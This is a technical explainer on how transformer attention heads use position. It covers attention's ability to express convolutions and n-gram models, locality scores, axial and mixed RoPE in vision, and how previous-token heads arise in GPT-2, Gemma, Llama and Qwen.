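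The construction gives each of the nine cells its own head. It sets the content-dependent part of the score to zero, so attention depends only on position. Head *h* then puts all its attention weight on one offset, $\Delta_h$, and contributes $x_{q+\Delta_h}W_V^hW_O^h$ to the output. The layer adds up the nine contributions. If $W_V^hW_O^h$ equals $C_{\Delta_h}$ for every head and the layer adds the constant *b*, the output equals the convolution exactly for every image.

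Dividing the work among heads also preserves direction, which a single head's value matrix does not mark. The head that reads from the left has its own matrices, so later layers can distinguish its contribution from those of other heads.

The full theorem is that $N_h$ heads can express any convolution whose filter is $\sqrt{N_h}$ pixels wide and high, provided that the positional encoding is relative, with at least three numbers for each offset, and the convolution has no more output channels than one head's value vector has entries. The second condition is restrictive because standard transformers divide the model's width among their heads. ViT-Base has 768 numbers per patch but only 64 per head, so nine of its heads could reproduce a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 output channels, but not one with 768.

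*Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses matrix rank to show that, for pixels, the construction has the fewest heads possible. For one output channel, a *K* × *K* filter is a table with *K*² rows, one per cell, and a column for each input channel. Each head contributes only one attention pattern multiplied by one set of channel weights, which is a table of rank 1. With enough input channels, some filters have rank *K*², and a sum of fewer than *K*² rank-1 tables cannot reach that rank.

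In an appendix, Cordonnier and colleagues relax the requirement that each head attend to a single cell, and ask only that combinations of the heads' attention patterns can isolate every cell. Suppose one text head always puts 80% of its attention on the previous token and 20% on the current one, and another does the reverse. Four thirds of the first head's output minus one third of the second's leaves only the previous token's contribution, and the value and output matrices can supply those factors. A layer can therefore isolate the previous token without having a head that attends only to it, as long as each head's split is the same at every position.

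### The same layout in text

An n-gram model predicts the next token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it, using a table with a row for every possible history. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that one transformer layer with *n* − 1 heads can reproduce any such model exactly. To predict the token at position *t*, head *h* puts all its weight on position *t* − *h*.

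To predict *fox* from *the quick brown*, the three heads of a 4-gram model fetch *brown*, *quick* and *the*. The model makes this prediction at *brown*, the last token, so the offsets from the reading position are 0, −1 and −2. The head at offset −1, which fetches *quick*, is a previous-token head.

This is the convolutional layout in one dimension. Cordonnier and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to sequences. There, *N* heads give a filter *N* tokens wide, and two numbers per offset are enough. A causal mask removes the cells to the right of the query and does not change the others.

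The two constructions gather their inputs with similar heads but combine them differently. A convolution adds up a separate contribution from each cell, so *quick* adds the same amount whether the next word is *brown* or *red*. An n-gram model's predictions must depend on the combination, because the words that follow *New York* differ from those that *New* and *York* would predict separately. Svete and Cotterell therefore combine the fetched tokens into a single index for the whole history and look up the corresponding row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a model that looks back two tokens needs 2.5 billion rows.

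Svete and Cotterell also replace the softmax in their proof, either with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, or with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. The softmax can bring the weight of a position the mask allows very close to zero, but not to exactly zero.

Some text models contain the offset-only score as an explicit part of their design. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutions and Self-Attention*, describe attention in these models as a lightweight convolution, which has one weight per offset and uses it for every entry of the vectors. In the simplest version, the score is

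$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \beta_{j-i},$$

where the model learns one number β for each offset. Google's T5 uses this term, which sets the head's positional kernel directly.

In another version, the weight at an offset also depends on the query token. The model learns a vector $r_{j-i}$ for each offset and adds the dot product $q_i \cdot r_{j-i}$ to the score. *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021) uses the same term for images, with a vector for each pair of row and column offsets, so the formulas for text and images differ only in the index.

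Chang and colleagues trained small versions of BERT with learned offset weights reaching eight tokens in each direction. Some kernels strongly favoured the previous or next token. Others declined gradually across earlier or later tokens, and a few were nearly flat or even gave less weight to nearby tokens. With the fixed weights β and no absolute embeddings, the small model averaged 74.5 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It scored 71.1 with absolute embeddings and 68.4 without any positional information. In full-size BERT, the scores were nearly equal, at 78.6 with fixed weights and 78.5 with absolute embeddings. Offset weights can evidently replace absolute embeddings in text, but a larger model seems to get the same information from either.

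### The score that picks out one cell

To make a head read one offset, Cordonnier and colleagues use a score that falls with the squared distance from a target:

$$s(\delta) = -\alpha\,\lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2 .$$

Δ is the offset the head should read, and α controls how sharply the score falls around it. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) calls α the locality strength. A large α concentrates the attention weight on the target, and a small one spreads it over the surrounding positions. These scores cover offset local heads, soft local heads (Δ = 0 with a small α) and strict local heads (Δ = 0 with a large α).

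On a line, a cell one step from the target scores α less than the target, and a cell two steps away scores 4α less. With α = 1, the target's share of the weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2(e^{-1} + e^{-4} + e^{-9} + \dots)} \approx \frac{1}{1.773} \approx 0.56 .$$

In two dimensions, the squared distance is the sum of a row part and a column part, so the share is the square of the one-dimensional share, or about 0.32. The table gives the shares far from any edge.

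| Cell | Line, α = 1 | Plane, α = 1 | Line, α = 3 | Plane, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 56% | 32% | 91% | 83% |
| Each cell one step away | 21% | 12% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Each diagonal cell | – | 4.3% | – | 0.2% |

With α = 1 on a plane, the four cells beside the target together get 47 per cent of the weight, more than the target itself. The same α therefore produces a fairly clear previous-token head in text and a blurry offset head in an image. A small increase in α makes up the difference. Putting 99 per cent of the weight on the target takes an α of about 5.3 on a line and 6.0 on a plane. Distant cells hardly matter because their scores fall so steeply, and doubling the number of nearest neighbours from two to four raises the required α by only ln 2, or about 0.7.

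The theorem requires all the weight on one cell, which the softmax only approaches as α grows. Cordonnier and colleagues suggest that α = 46 is enough in practice because the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. This confuses powers of 10 with powers of *e*. At α = 46 the neighbour's weight is about 10⁻²⁰, and α would have to be about 104 for that weight to round to zero. The mistake is harmless because a weight of 10⁻²⁰ is already far too small to change a 32-bit sum of ordinary numbers.

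A head could also compute this score from absolute positions. If $p_q$ and $p_k$ are the positions of query and key, then

$$-\alpha\lVert p_k - p_q - \Delta\rVert^2 = 2\alpha\,(p_q+\Delta)\cdot p_k - \alpha\lVert p_k\rVert^2 - \alpha\lVert p_q+\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The other terms are the dot product of a query vector $(2\alpha(p_q + \Delta), -\alpha)$ and a key vector $(p_k, \lVert p_k\rVert^2)$. Each vector needs two numbers for text and three for an image.

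The difficulty is keeping content out of the score. Li, Chen and colleagues note that their construction fails if a model has only absolute embeddings, because the model adds these to the content and the same matrices then apply to both, so setting the matrices to zero would remove position along with content. Svete and Cotterell avoid the problem by storing token identity and position in separate entries of each vector. GPT-2 and the standard vision transformer both add absolute embeddings to their inputs, so neither meets the conditions of the convolution theorem as stated. Heads in these models can come close to an offset-only score only if content and position point in sufficiently different directions.

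### More neighbours and more edges

A token in the middle of a text has two adjacent tokens, but a causal model lets it attend only to the earlier one. A patch in the middle of an image has four neighbours that share a side with it, or eight counting diagonals. If each head attends to one relative position, covering the query's own position and everything one step away takes two heads in causal text, three in bidirectional text and nine in an image. Covering everything up to two steps away takes three, five and 25 heads.

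Using patches as tokens reduces the number of heads needed for filters that operate on pixels. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that nine heads are enough when the filter is less than twice as wide as a patch, and that nine are necessary if the filter is also at least three pixels wide. A 5 × 5 filter needs 25 heads if every pixel is a token, but nine if the tokens are patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Such a filter reaches only as far as the adjacent patches, so each head can fetch a whole patch and the output matrix can select the pixels.

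They call the result realistic because ViT-Base has 12 heads in each layer, which is enough for the construction. But their proof also assumes that each head is at least as wide as the model, so that it can copy a whole patch vector. The heads of ViT-Base are too narrow for this, at a twelfth of the model's width.

The nine heads also supply very unequal numbers of pixels. A 3 × 3 filter on a 16 × 16-pixel patch needs 68 pixels from outside the patch. The four neighbours that share a side supply 64 of them, and the four diagonal neighbours supply one each. This may be one reason why Walmer and colleagues found mostly horizontal and vertical offsets in trained models, though they didn't test it. Two layers can also reach a diagonal patch, with a head in one layer reading from the right and a head in a later layer reading from below.

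The second dimension also puts more positions at an edge. In a 14 × 14 grid, 52 of the 196 patches lie on the border and lack at least one of their eight neighbours, whereas in a 196-token text processed with bidirectional attention, only the two end tokens lack a neighbour.

When a head's target is missing, the softmax weights still sum to 1. For a right-neighbour head with α = 3 and a query halfway down the right edge of the image, the query's own patch is the closest one to the missing target, so it gets about 91 per cent of the weight, much as the first token of a causal text attends to itself. A convolution usually treats cells outside the image as zeros. To make the two agree, Cordonnier and colleagues add a border of zeros, one pixel wide for a 3 × 3 filter, around the image before applying attention.

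### An image in a single row

Treating an image as a long text avoids the second dimension except at the edges of the grid. In a grid 14 patches wide, the flattened sequence puts the patch above a query at offset −14 and the patch to its left at −1. Both offsets are constant, so a text-style head could in principle learn either. But if the query is in the leftmost column, offset −1 leads to the patch at the far right of the row above.

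| Intended neighbour | Offset in the sequence | Where the offset leads from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | From the first column, to the end of the row above |
| Above | −14 | From the top row, to a position before the start |
| Above left | −15 | From the first column, to the end of the row two above |
| Above right | −13 | From the last column, to the start of the same row |

The offsets also depend on the width of the image. If a larger image gives a grid 16 patches wide, the patch above is at −16, and the patch at −14 is two columns to the right of it.

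Flattening the image into a sequence harms soft local heads more than offset heads. A score that falls smoothly with distance in the flattened sequence spreads the weight along the row and leaves out the patches directly above and below, which are 14 steps away. To cover a round neighbourhood, the score would need separate peaks around −14, 0 and +14. *nD-RoPE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that ordinary RoPE performs poorly on flattened images, even with refined numbering, because spatial structure is lost. A model with a learned table of absolute positions can avoid this problem because it can learn the grid during training.

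### A row term plus a column term

Many models that do use two coordinates treat them separately, so that a head's score is the sum of a row term and a column term. The exponential turns the sum into a product:

$$s(\delta) = f(\delta_r) + g(\delta_c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w(\delta) = A(\delta_r)\,B(\delta_c).$$

Such a head can pick out any single cell. For example, it reads the patch above and to the right if *A* peaks at −1 and *B* at +1. The squared-distance score has this form, so the 32 per cent in the plane is the square of the 56 per cent on the line.

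Some combinations of cells are out of reach. For the four diagonal neighbours, the product form implies

$$w(-1,-1)\;w(+1,+1) = w(-1,+1)\;w(+1,-1),$$

because both sides contain the same four factors. If a head puts equal weight on the upper-left and lower-right patches, the other two diagonal patches together must get at least as much. The most it can then give each of the favoured patches is a quarter. A head that gives a quarter each to the patches above, below, left and right, and nothing to its own patch, is impossible for the same reason. Text has no counterpart to this limit, because with one coordinate a score can in principle take any value at each offset.

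The restriction applies to one head and one query. Two heads can each read one cell of a diagonal pair, so the restriction does not weaken the convolution theorem, which does not require any head to read more than one cell. An attention map averaged over many queries can also show two opposite diagonal spots, if some queries attend more to one and some to the other.

Cordonnier and colleagues trained networks with a learned encoding of this separable kind, in which each row offset and each column offset has its own vector. In another experiment, they added the product $\delta_r\delta_c$ to the squared-distance score, which allows a head's attention to stretch along a diagonal. The trained heads took on stretched shapes, especially in the higher layers. But accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 93.4 per cent, against 93.8 without the extra term, so diagonal shapes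 seem to help little in recognising objects in small pictures.

Absolute embeddings that consist of a row part and a column part have the same restriction in the first layer, since the dot product of any query with such a key is a row term plus a column term. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' test, such embeddings did about as well as a table with a freely learned embedding for each position, so here too the restriction seems to hurt a classifier's performance only slightly. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* treats embeddings made from sine waves as an exception, arguing that the dot product can mix waves from the two axes. The dot product can multiply the query's row wave by the key's column wave, but for a given query the score is still a row term plus a column term. Later attention layers are less restricted because the layers between them can combine the two coordinates.

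### Rotations that mix the axes

In a rotary model, each pair of numbers in the query and key contributes a wave to the score. For fixed content, the sum is

$$s(\delta) = \sum_t c_t \cos(\theta_t\cdot\delta + \varphi_t).$$

The angle $\theta_t$ is how far pair *t* turns per step. The query and key vectors determine the strength $c_t$ and the phase $\varphi_t$. In text, $\theta_t$ and δ are single numbers, while in an image each has two components, one for rows and one for columns. The phase determines where the wave peaks. With a turn of 30° per step and a phase of 30°, for example, the peak is at offset −1. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* shows that the query and key matrices can produce any phase, so the model needs no extra parameters for it.

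In axial RoPE, one of the two angles is always zero, so the score is a row term plus a column term, and the weights are a row factor times a column factor. *A Circular Argument* (2025) shows the resulting attention patterns, which look like grids aligned with the axes.

Mixed RoPE lifts the restriction by letting both angles differ from zero. Two pairs are enough to favour one diagonal over the other. Let both turn 90° per column, and let one turn −90° and the other +90° per row. If they contribute with opposite signs, their sum is

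$$c\cos\big(90^\circ(\delta_c-\delta_r)\big) - c\cos\big(90^\circ(\delta_c+\delta_r)\big) = 2c\,\sin(90^\circ\delta_r)\,\sin(90^\circ\delta_c).$$

The upper-left and lower-right patches score +2*c*, the other two diagonal patches score −2*c*, and the query's own patch and the four that share an edge with it score 0. With *c* = 2, the two highest-scoring patches together get about 96 per cent of the weight within the 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Over a whole image the pattern would repeat every four patches, so waves with longer periods would have to keep the weight near the query.

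In experiments, mixed RoPE usually does better than axial RoPE, but the gap is smaller than either one's gain over absolute embeddings. With ViT-Base as the backbone of an object detector, average precision was 49.4 for absolute embeddings, 50.8 for axial RoPE and 51.2 for mixed RoPE. Axial RoPE did better when ViT-Large was used to label every pixel, scoring 51.8 to mixed RoPE's 51.5. Mixed RoPE also learns its angles separately for each head, while axial RoPE keeps them fixed, so mixed RoPE's advantage could come from this learning instead of from handling diagonal directions.

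Li, Wu and colleagues examined the learned angles in one layer of a mixed model. They found that many had collapsed into irregular clusters of slow rotations, which pointed in some directions much more than others. They propose using fixed directions spaced evenly around the circle. In two dimensions, there are three, at 120° to each other. One layer is a small sample, but it illustrates that a model that can use any direction may still use only a few.

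### What heads can express and what they learn

The theorems establish what attention heads can express, but a trained network may do something else. Li, Chen and colleagues note that vision transformers do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets, even though a suitable attention layer can express any convolution. They conclude that the transformers' problem there is generalising from few examples, not a lack of expressive power. *ConViT* (2021) reduces this problem by starting some of its attention layers as convolutions.

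Cordonnier and colleagues looked for their construction in trained networks. They trained six-layer models with nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10 and gave the heads increasing freedom.

| Score | Accuracy | Heads that match the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to a learned target, no content | 93.8% | Targets form a grid around the query, close in layers 1 and 2 and wider in layers 3 to 6 |
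| Learned vector for each row and column offset, no content | 91.8% | Some heads in layers 1 and 2, and a few in layer 3 |
| The same vectors together with content | 87.1% | Some heads in layers 2 and 3 |

A small convolutional network, ResNet-18, also reached 93.8 per cent. Each head in the first experiment can only have a single round peak, so the result shows where training puts the peaks, but not whether other heads would develop them. The third experiment is closest to an ordinary transformer. Its evidence is weaker but more telling, because some heads kept a constant offset from the query although they were free to follow content. Unlike the standard vision transformer, however, all three networks used relative encodings and read almost individual pixels.

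The same researchers also pruned the network that allowed stretched shapes, removing 15 of its 54 heads because their attention was extremely thin or nearly uniform. Each of the first five layers kept between three and eight heads, too few for a full 3 × 3 filter. After a few more epochs of training, accuracy returned to 93.4 per cent, so the network evidently did not depend on complete 3 × 3 convolutions in those layers.

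For text, Svete and Cotterell show that one head per position is only one of several layouts that work. A stack of *n* − 1 layers with one previous-token head each can pass tokens forward step by step, so that the last layer has the whole history. A single head in one layer is also enough if it spreads its weight over the last *n* − 1 tokens and the copied vectors record each token's position. That head would look like a soft local head on an attention map, yet it would preserve word order. Svete and Cotterell conclude that nobody can tell whether a model has learned an n-gram model from where its individual heads attend, and they don't suggest that trained models use their constructions. Cordonnier and colleagues ran no experiments on text and claim only that attention can convolve it.

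## How does a language model's head find the previous token?

Trained language models have at least two ways to make a head attend to the previous token. In GPT-2 small, the early previous-token heads give later positions higher scores, give the current token a low score, and depend on the causal mask to remove all tokens after the current one. In models with RoPE, a head can give offset −1 the highest score directly, without needing the mask. The two methods produce similar attention maps.

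### Where GPT-2 gets its fine position information

Nearly half of the heads in GPT-2 small are previous-token heads under a loose definition. In 69 of the 144, the average attention weight is higher at offset −1 than at any other offset. These heads differ greatly in strength. L3H3 (layer 3, head 3, counting both from zero) puts roughly 67 per cent of its attention on the previous token, while L4H11 puts about 99 per cent there, far more than any other head.

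GPT-2 has a learned position vector for each of its 1,024 positions. A head at position 50 could in principle turn that position's vector into a query that matches the vector for position 49. The squared-distance score in the previous section works this way.

One test that counts against this explanation replaces each run of ten position vectors with their average, so that all ten positions start with the same position vector. If the heads used these vectors to tell neighbours apart, their attention would blur across the group, but the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly change. GPT-2 also still gives over 99 per cent probability to the right word on a prompt that requires tracking the order of *apple* and *orange*. Averaging over groups of 20 also does little harm, and performance starts to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100.

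The causal mask can supply the missing positional detail, because each token can attend to one more position than the token before it. Early heads that spread their attention evenly over the allowed positions therefore give slightly different outputs at neighbouring tokens, and later layers can read this difference from the residual stream.

Feeding the model a single word repeated 1,024 times shows what position information it has by a given layer. The content is the same everywhere, so what remains after subtracting the average vector reflects position. The choice of word makes almost no difference. GPT-2's original position vectors and these computed ones both lie along helices, which occupy nearly the same dimensions but have different shapes.

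The early previous-token heads rely on the computed vectors. Averaging these vectors in groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages that head's attention pattern, whereas averaging the original vectors has almost no effect.

### A rising score and a suppressed current token

Before the mask and the softmax, L2H2 uses this information to give later positions near the current token higher scores than earlier ones. The current token's own score is well below this trend because the head gives low scores to tokens whose vectors resemble the current token's. The mask then removes all positions after the current token. This leaves the previous token with the highest score, so it gets the most weight.

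Suppose the scores rise by exactly 1 per token. In a text of 100 tokens, a head reading from position 50 would have these weights:

| Setting | Offset −3 | Offset −2 | Offset −1 | Current token | Last token of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask on, current token excluded | 9% | 23% | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Mask on, current token follows the trend | 3% | 9% | 23% | 63% | 0 |
| Mask off, current token excluded | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 | 63% |

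Both the mask and the low score for the current token are necessary. Without the low score, the head attends mostly to the current token. Without the mask, its attention moves to the end of the text, and the previous token's weight falls below 10⁻²².

If the score rises by *s* per token, the previous token's share of attention is $1 - e^{-s}$, so L3H3's 67 per cent corresponds to a rise of about 1.1. A head using only this method would need a rise of about 4.6 per token to reach L4H11's 99 per cent.

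When position vectors change slowly, a score that rises with position separates adjacent tokens much better than one that peaks at the target. If the vectors lie on a circle and turn by 1° per token, a query pointing straight at the target gives the target a score of 1 and its neighbours cos 1°, a gap of only 0.00015. A query pointing along the circle, towards later positions, gives adjacent tokens scores that differ by sin 1°, or 0.017, which is over a hundred times larger. The larger gap matters because information about content leaks into the dimensions that carry position, and even a small amount could outweigh a gap of 0.00015.

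The low score for the current token depends on content, so the method can fail when a token repeats. In *she had had enough*, the second *had* follows an identical token, so the head gives both a low score. If the scores rise by 1 per token and the head excludes both copies, *she* gets most of the weight. The early heads therefore don't follow a purely positional rule, although their average maps show a stripe at offset −1.

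### How L4H11 gets a cleaner result

L4H11's pre-mask scores show a bright line one step before the main diagonal, so this head directly raises the previous token's score. The early heads instead show a dark line on the main diagonal, where current tokens get low scores.

A head can easily raise or lower the scores of tokens that resemble the current one by comparing their vectors. It can favour the previous token in the same way only if the current token's vector already contains information about that token, which earlier previous-token heads can provide. The dark diagonal is clearest in six heads: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. The last five are in GPT-2's third and fourth layers, where its local kernels are most concentrated.

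In *the cat sat*, an early head at *sat* might copy a blurred mix that is mostly *cat* with some *the*. L4H11 could then compare this mix with the keys and find the best match at *cat*. Because it could use several such mixes, and because softmax magnifies differences between scores, L4H11 could attend far more sharply than any of the heads that produced the mixes. It is still unclear which features of the two tokens L4H11 compares.

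Two tests support this account. The first stops every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3, but leaves the position vectors intact. This disrupts L4H11's pattern, so the head depends on information that earlier layers moved from the previous position. The second test averages the computed position vectors in groups of ten just before L4H11. This does little damage, although the same change does much more damage just before L2H2.

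The blocking test does not show that the six early heads are the source, because it also affects the heads that spread their attention evenly. Disabling only those six would be a better test. The evidence also comes largely from attention maps of single passages, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how often GPT-2 uses it.

L4H11 also has trouble when a word occurs twice in a row, as one would expect if it depends on the early heads. If so, it probably also depends indirectly on the mask. Its own scores peak at offset −1, but without the mask the early heads would attend to later tokens and stop supplying the information it needs. The model uses L4H11's output when it copies repeated text.

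### Lining up queries and keys with RoPE

RoPE gives a head a more direct way to find the previous token. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues studied it in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2024). Each head in this model splits every query and key into 128 pairs of numbers. RoPE rotates the fastest pair by 1 radian (about 57°) per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

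A pair's contribution to a score cannot exceed its length in the query times its length in the key. The researchers averaged these lengths over ten quotations from Shakespeare to see which pairs could matter most. Across the model, the slow pairs are the longest. But two heads in the first layer make unusual use of the fastest pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, apparently regardless of meaning. The researchers found this connection consistent enough to identify positional heads by their use of the fastest pairs. They report similar results for Llama 3.1 8B.

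Their explanation begins with a head that has the same query vector for every token. The keys are also all identical, but point one rotation step ahead of the query. RoPE turns the query at position *i* by *i* steps and the key at *i* − 1 by *i* − 1 steps. The extra step in the key makes up the difference, so the two line up exactly. If ψ is the query vector and one pair turns by an angle *g* per token, the score at offset δ (leaving out the usual division) is

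$$s(\delta) = \lVert\psi\rVert^2\cos\big((\delta+1)\,g\big),$$

which is highest at δ = −1.

With the fastest pair, the current token and the token two back each score 54 per cent of the maximum, so the target leads by 0.46 of the maximum. For a vector that turns 1° per token, the lead is 0.00015 of the maximum. Pointing straight at the target therefore works well with fast rotation but badly with slowly changing position vectors like those in the example above.

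This method does not need the mask. The target's closest neighbours are the current token and the token two back, and the mask removes neither. Every later token is at least two steps from the target, so removing the mask would add competitors but leave the highest score at offset −1. This follows from the formula, but Barbero and colleagues did not test it by running Gemma without its mask.

### Why one pair is not enough

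A single rotating pair gives some distant tokens nearly the same score as the previous token. A pair that rotates 1 radian per token makes almost exactly seven full turns in 44 tokens, so the token at offset −45 scores 99.98 per cent as much as the previous token, at offset −1.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, prove that a head can still retrieve any fixed offset with the fastest pair alone. They give every token's vector an entry that always equals 1, and the head builds its query and key from that entry, so its scores do not depend on content. For a target *m* tokens back, the score is $\beta\cos(\delta + m)$. In a text of at most *N* tokens, the target's weight is at least

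$$1 - N e^{-\beta\Delta_N}, \qquad \Delta_N = \min_{1\le u\le N}(1-\cos u),$$

where *u* runs over whole numbers. No whole number of radians is exactly a whole number of turns, so $\Delta_N$ is never zero and a large enough β always works.

The β needed to guarantee 99 per cent of the weight soon becomes impractical as the number of tokens grows. Under the bound, it is about 170 for 10 tokens, 59,000 for 100 and 6 billion for 1,000. The last figure is so large because 710 radians is within 0.00006 radians of 113 full turns.

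Using several pairs removes most of these near ties. In the standard schedule for 128 pairs, the second-fastest pair turns by 0.93 radians per token. At offset −45, the key in that pair points almost directly away from the query, so if the pair is as long as the fastest one, it cancels the fastest pair's high score. Gemma's positional heads use a group of fast pairs. Barbero and colleagues found that one of these heads had sharp attention even though none of its pairs was longer than 10.

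A head can also combine the fast pairs with content, so a head that uses the positional method isn't necessarily a previous-token head. The same researchers describe a Gemma head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start-of-text marker otherwise. The fast pairs seem to limit the search to the previous position, while a slow pair seems to draw attention to the start marker when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

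It is less clear that a model needs the fastest pairs. Barbero and colleagues trained versions of the smaller Gemma 2B from scratch, including one without rotation in the fastest quarter of its pairs. The fastest remaining pair in that version turns by about 6° per token, which makes lining up with one neighbour much harder. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, still differed little from that of the version with ordinary RoPE. It was 4.459 against 4.463 on their Wiki dataset, and 6.468 against 6.443 on a set of instructions.

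The researchers do not report whether that version still had previous-token heads. It could have formed them by using longer vectors to make up for the slower rotation. It could also have used a rising score and the mask, as GPT-2 does, because RoPE allows a head to point its query towards later positions.

### What a head cannot do without position

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without positional encoding cannot learn the previous-token pattern. They count a head as learning the pattern only if, for any ε above zero and a fixed maximum length, it can put more than 1 − ε of its attention weight on the previous token at every position that has one.

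The proof uses a repeated word, as in the earlier example *the cat saw the dog*. The sequence is a start marker followed by the same word twice. The query at the third position has to give both copies equal weight, and each gets less than half because the start marker must get some. The same example also rules out a head that attends only to the current token.

The proof uses a causal mask throughout, but the mask does not help tell the two copies apart because it allows attention to both. Fast rotation solves this problem because the copies are at different offsets.

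The result holds for a single head in isolation, whose input vectors contain only the identity of each token. That describes the first layer of a model without positional encoding, but not later layers, where earlier heads may already have used the mask to make the two copies different. Barbero and colleagues note this limit. L4H11 relies on earlier layers in a similar way, although GPT-2 has positional embeddings.

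### Slash-dominant heads in three models

Cheng and colleagues tested the positional account on many more heads, using Gemma-7B and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which use RoPE. For each head, they averaged the attention weight at each offset over 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens. They left out the first four positions because these often act as attention sinks. They counted a head as slash-dominant at an offset from 0 to −4 if its average weight there was at least 0.1. This threshold is more than 60 times what evenly spread attention would give, but a head can still meet it with 90 per cent of its weight elsewhere.

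The full lists in their appendix contain these numbers of heads:

| Offset | Gemma-7B (448 heads) | Llama3-8B (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| −2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| −3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| −4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Some heads pass at several offsets. One first-layer head in Gemma passes at all four, so it has a broad local kernel instead of a single target. In all three models, heads that pass at offset −1 occur from the first layer to the last.

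The researchers then replaced the documents with random tokens drawn uniformly from each model's vocabulary. This changes the content completely but leaves the positions unchanged. The next table gives the results for the strongest previous-token head in each model, along with two further measurements.

| Measurement | Gemma-7B, L0H7 | Llama3-8B, L0H2 | Qwen2.5-7B, L21H15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score on documents | 0.904 | 0.560 | 0.699 |
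| Score on random tokens | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.840 |
| Queries: share along one direction | 0.888 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| Keys: share along one direction | 0.942 | 0.860 | 0.712 |
| Head's inputs: share along one direction | 0.343 | 0.310 | 0.235 |
| Score without six fast rotations | 0.043 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Score without six medium rotations | 0.902 | 0.530 | 0.653 |
| Score without six slow rotations | 0.902 | 0.557 | 0.693 |

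The Gemma head is probably the one that Barbero and colleagues found. They number the two positional heads in the first layer 5 and 8, while Cheng and colleagues find the strongest current-token and previous-token heads there at 4 and 7. The numbers match if Barbero and colleagues count from one and Cheng and colleagues count from zero.

All three heads attend to the previous token more on random tokens than on real documents. Other heads change even more, such as Gemma's L19H13, which goes from 0.364 to 0.741. Meaningful text apparently draws some of these heads' attention elsewhere. A head that joined split words would probably attend to the previous token less on random tokens, because random text contains few sensible words to join. Some heads' scores do fall on random tokens, such as Qwen's L6H15, which drops from 0.114 to 0.049 at offset −4. But most of the heads Cheng and colleagues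 tested keep at least half their original score.

The test shows that the pattern does not depend on sensible content. They conclude that it is intrinsic to the architecture, but the models kept their trained weights throughout, so the test cannot show that the architecture produces the pattern without training.

### Nearly constant queries and keys

The middle rows of the table help to explain why content matters so little. Cheng and colleagues took the queries from all the tokens, before any rotation, and measured the share of their total squared length that lies along the single direction that captures the most of it. A share of 1 means that every query is a multiple of the same vector, in which case the collection is called rank-one. They did the same for the keys and for the vectors that enter the head. The inputs vary widely, but the queries and keys vary much less. In each model, the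 average share over the slash-dominant heads with short offsets exceeds 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both.

The lengths of the queries and keys also change little from token to token. Each score is still the sum of waves from the previous section, $\sum_t c_t\cos(\theta_t\delta+\varphi_t)$, but the strengths $c_t$ and phases $\varphi_t$ are nearly the same for all tokens, so one curve relates score to offset throughout the text. The head attends to the offsets at which the waves reinforce one another.

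The keys of Qwen's L21H15 fit less well. Their share along one direction is only 0.712, and 95 per cent of their squared length is spread over 33 of 128 dimensions. Keys that vary with content could still give a score that depends only on offset if they vary mainly in dimension pairs where the query is short, because those pairs add little to the score. The rank measurements do not show whether they do.

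Cheng and colleagues traced the near-constant vectors in the first layer to two sources. Token vectors in Gemma and Llama share a common component, which the query and key matrices pick out. Qwen adds a learned constant to every query and key, and this constant is large enough to outweigh the part that depends on the token. Both serve the same purpose as the entry that always equals 1 in the construction by Chen and colleagues. GPT-2's early heads also have to reduce the influence of content on position, but they use comparisons between tokens to suppress the current one.

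To find out which rotation speeds matter, Cheng and colleagues left six pairs at a time unrotated. In the three heads in the table, only removing the fast rotations does much damage, which agrees with Barbero and colleagues. The result for Gemma's L19H13 is less informative, because its score falls from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever of the three groups they leave unrotated. The identical drop suggests that something else in the recalculation lowered the score.

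### Heads that attend hundreds of tokens back

Cheng and colleagues also looked for heads that attend at a constant offset of 500 to 5,000 tokens. They lowered the threshold to 0.001, about five times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over 5,000 tokens. They found such heads in Llama and Qwen, including Qwen heads at offsets of −804, −937 and −1,934. These heads also keep their patterns on random tokens and have nearly constant queries or keys. The researchers excluded offsets from 5 to 499 because they thought the effects of meaning and position would be too hard to separate in that range.

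The long offsets may be accidental. *WavePrune* shows a previous-token head in Qwen3-8B whose attention leaks onto many other diagonals, which the paper calls ghosts. They arise from the near tie described above, in which a pair returns to almost the same angle after one or more full turns. The paper proves that using more pairs cannot remove ghosts completely. If all the queries are identical and all the keys are identical, infinitely many offsets score within any chosen margin of the maximum, although they may be far beyond the length of any real text.

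Restricting each pair to its first full turn removed the ghost diagonals and raised Qwen3-8B's score on HELMET, a test of long-context tasks, from 35.7 to 40.0. Performance improved without these slash patterns, so not all slash patterns were useful.

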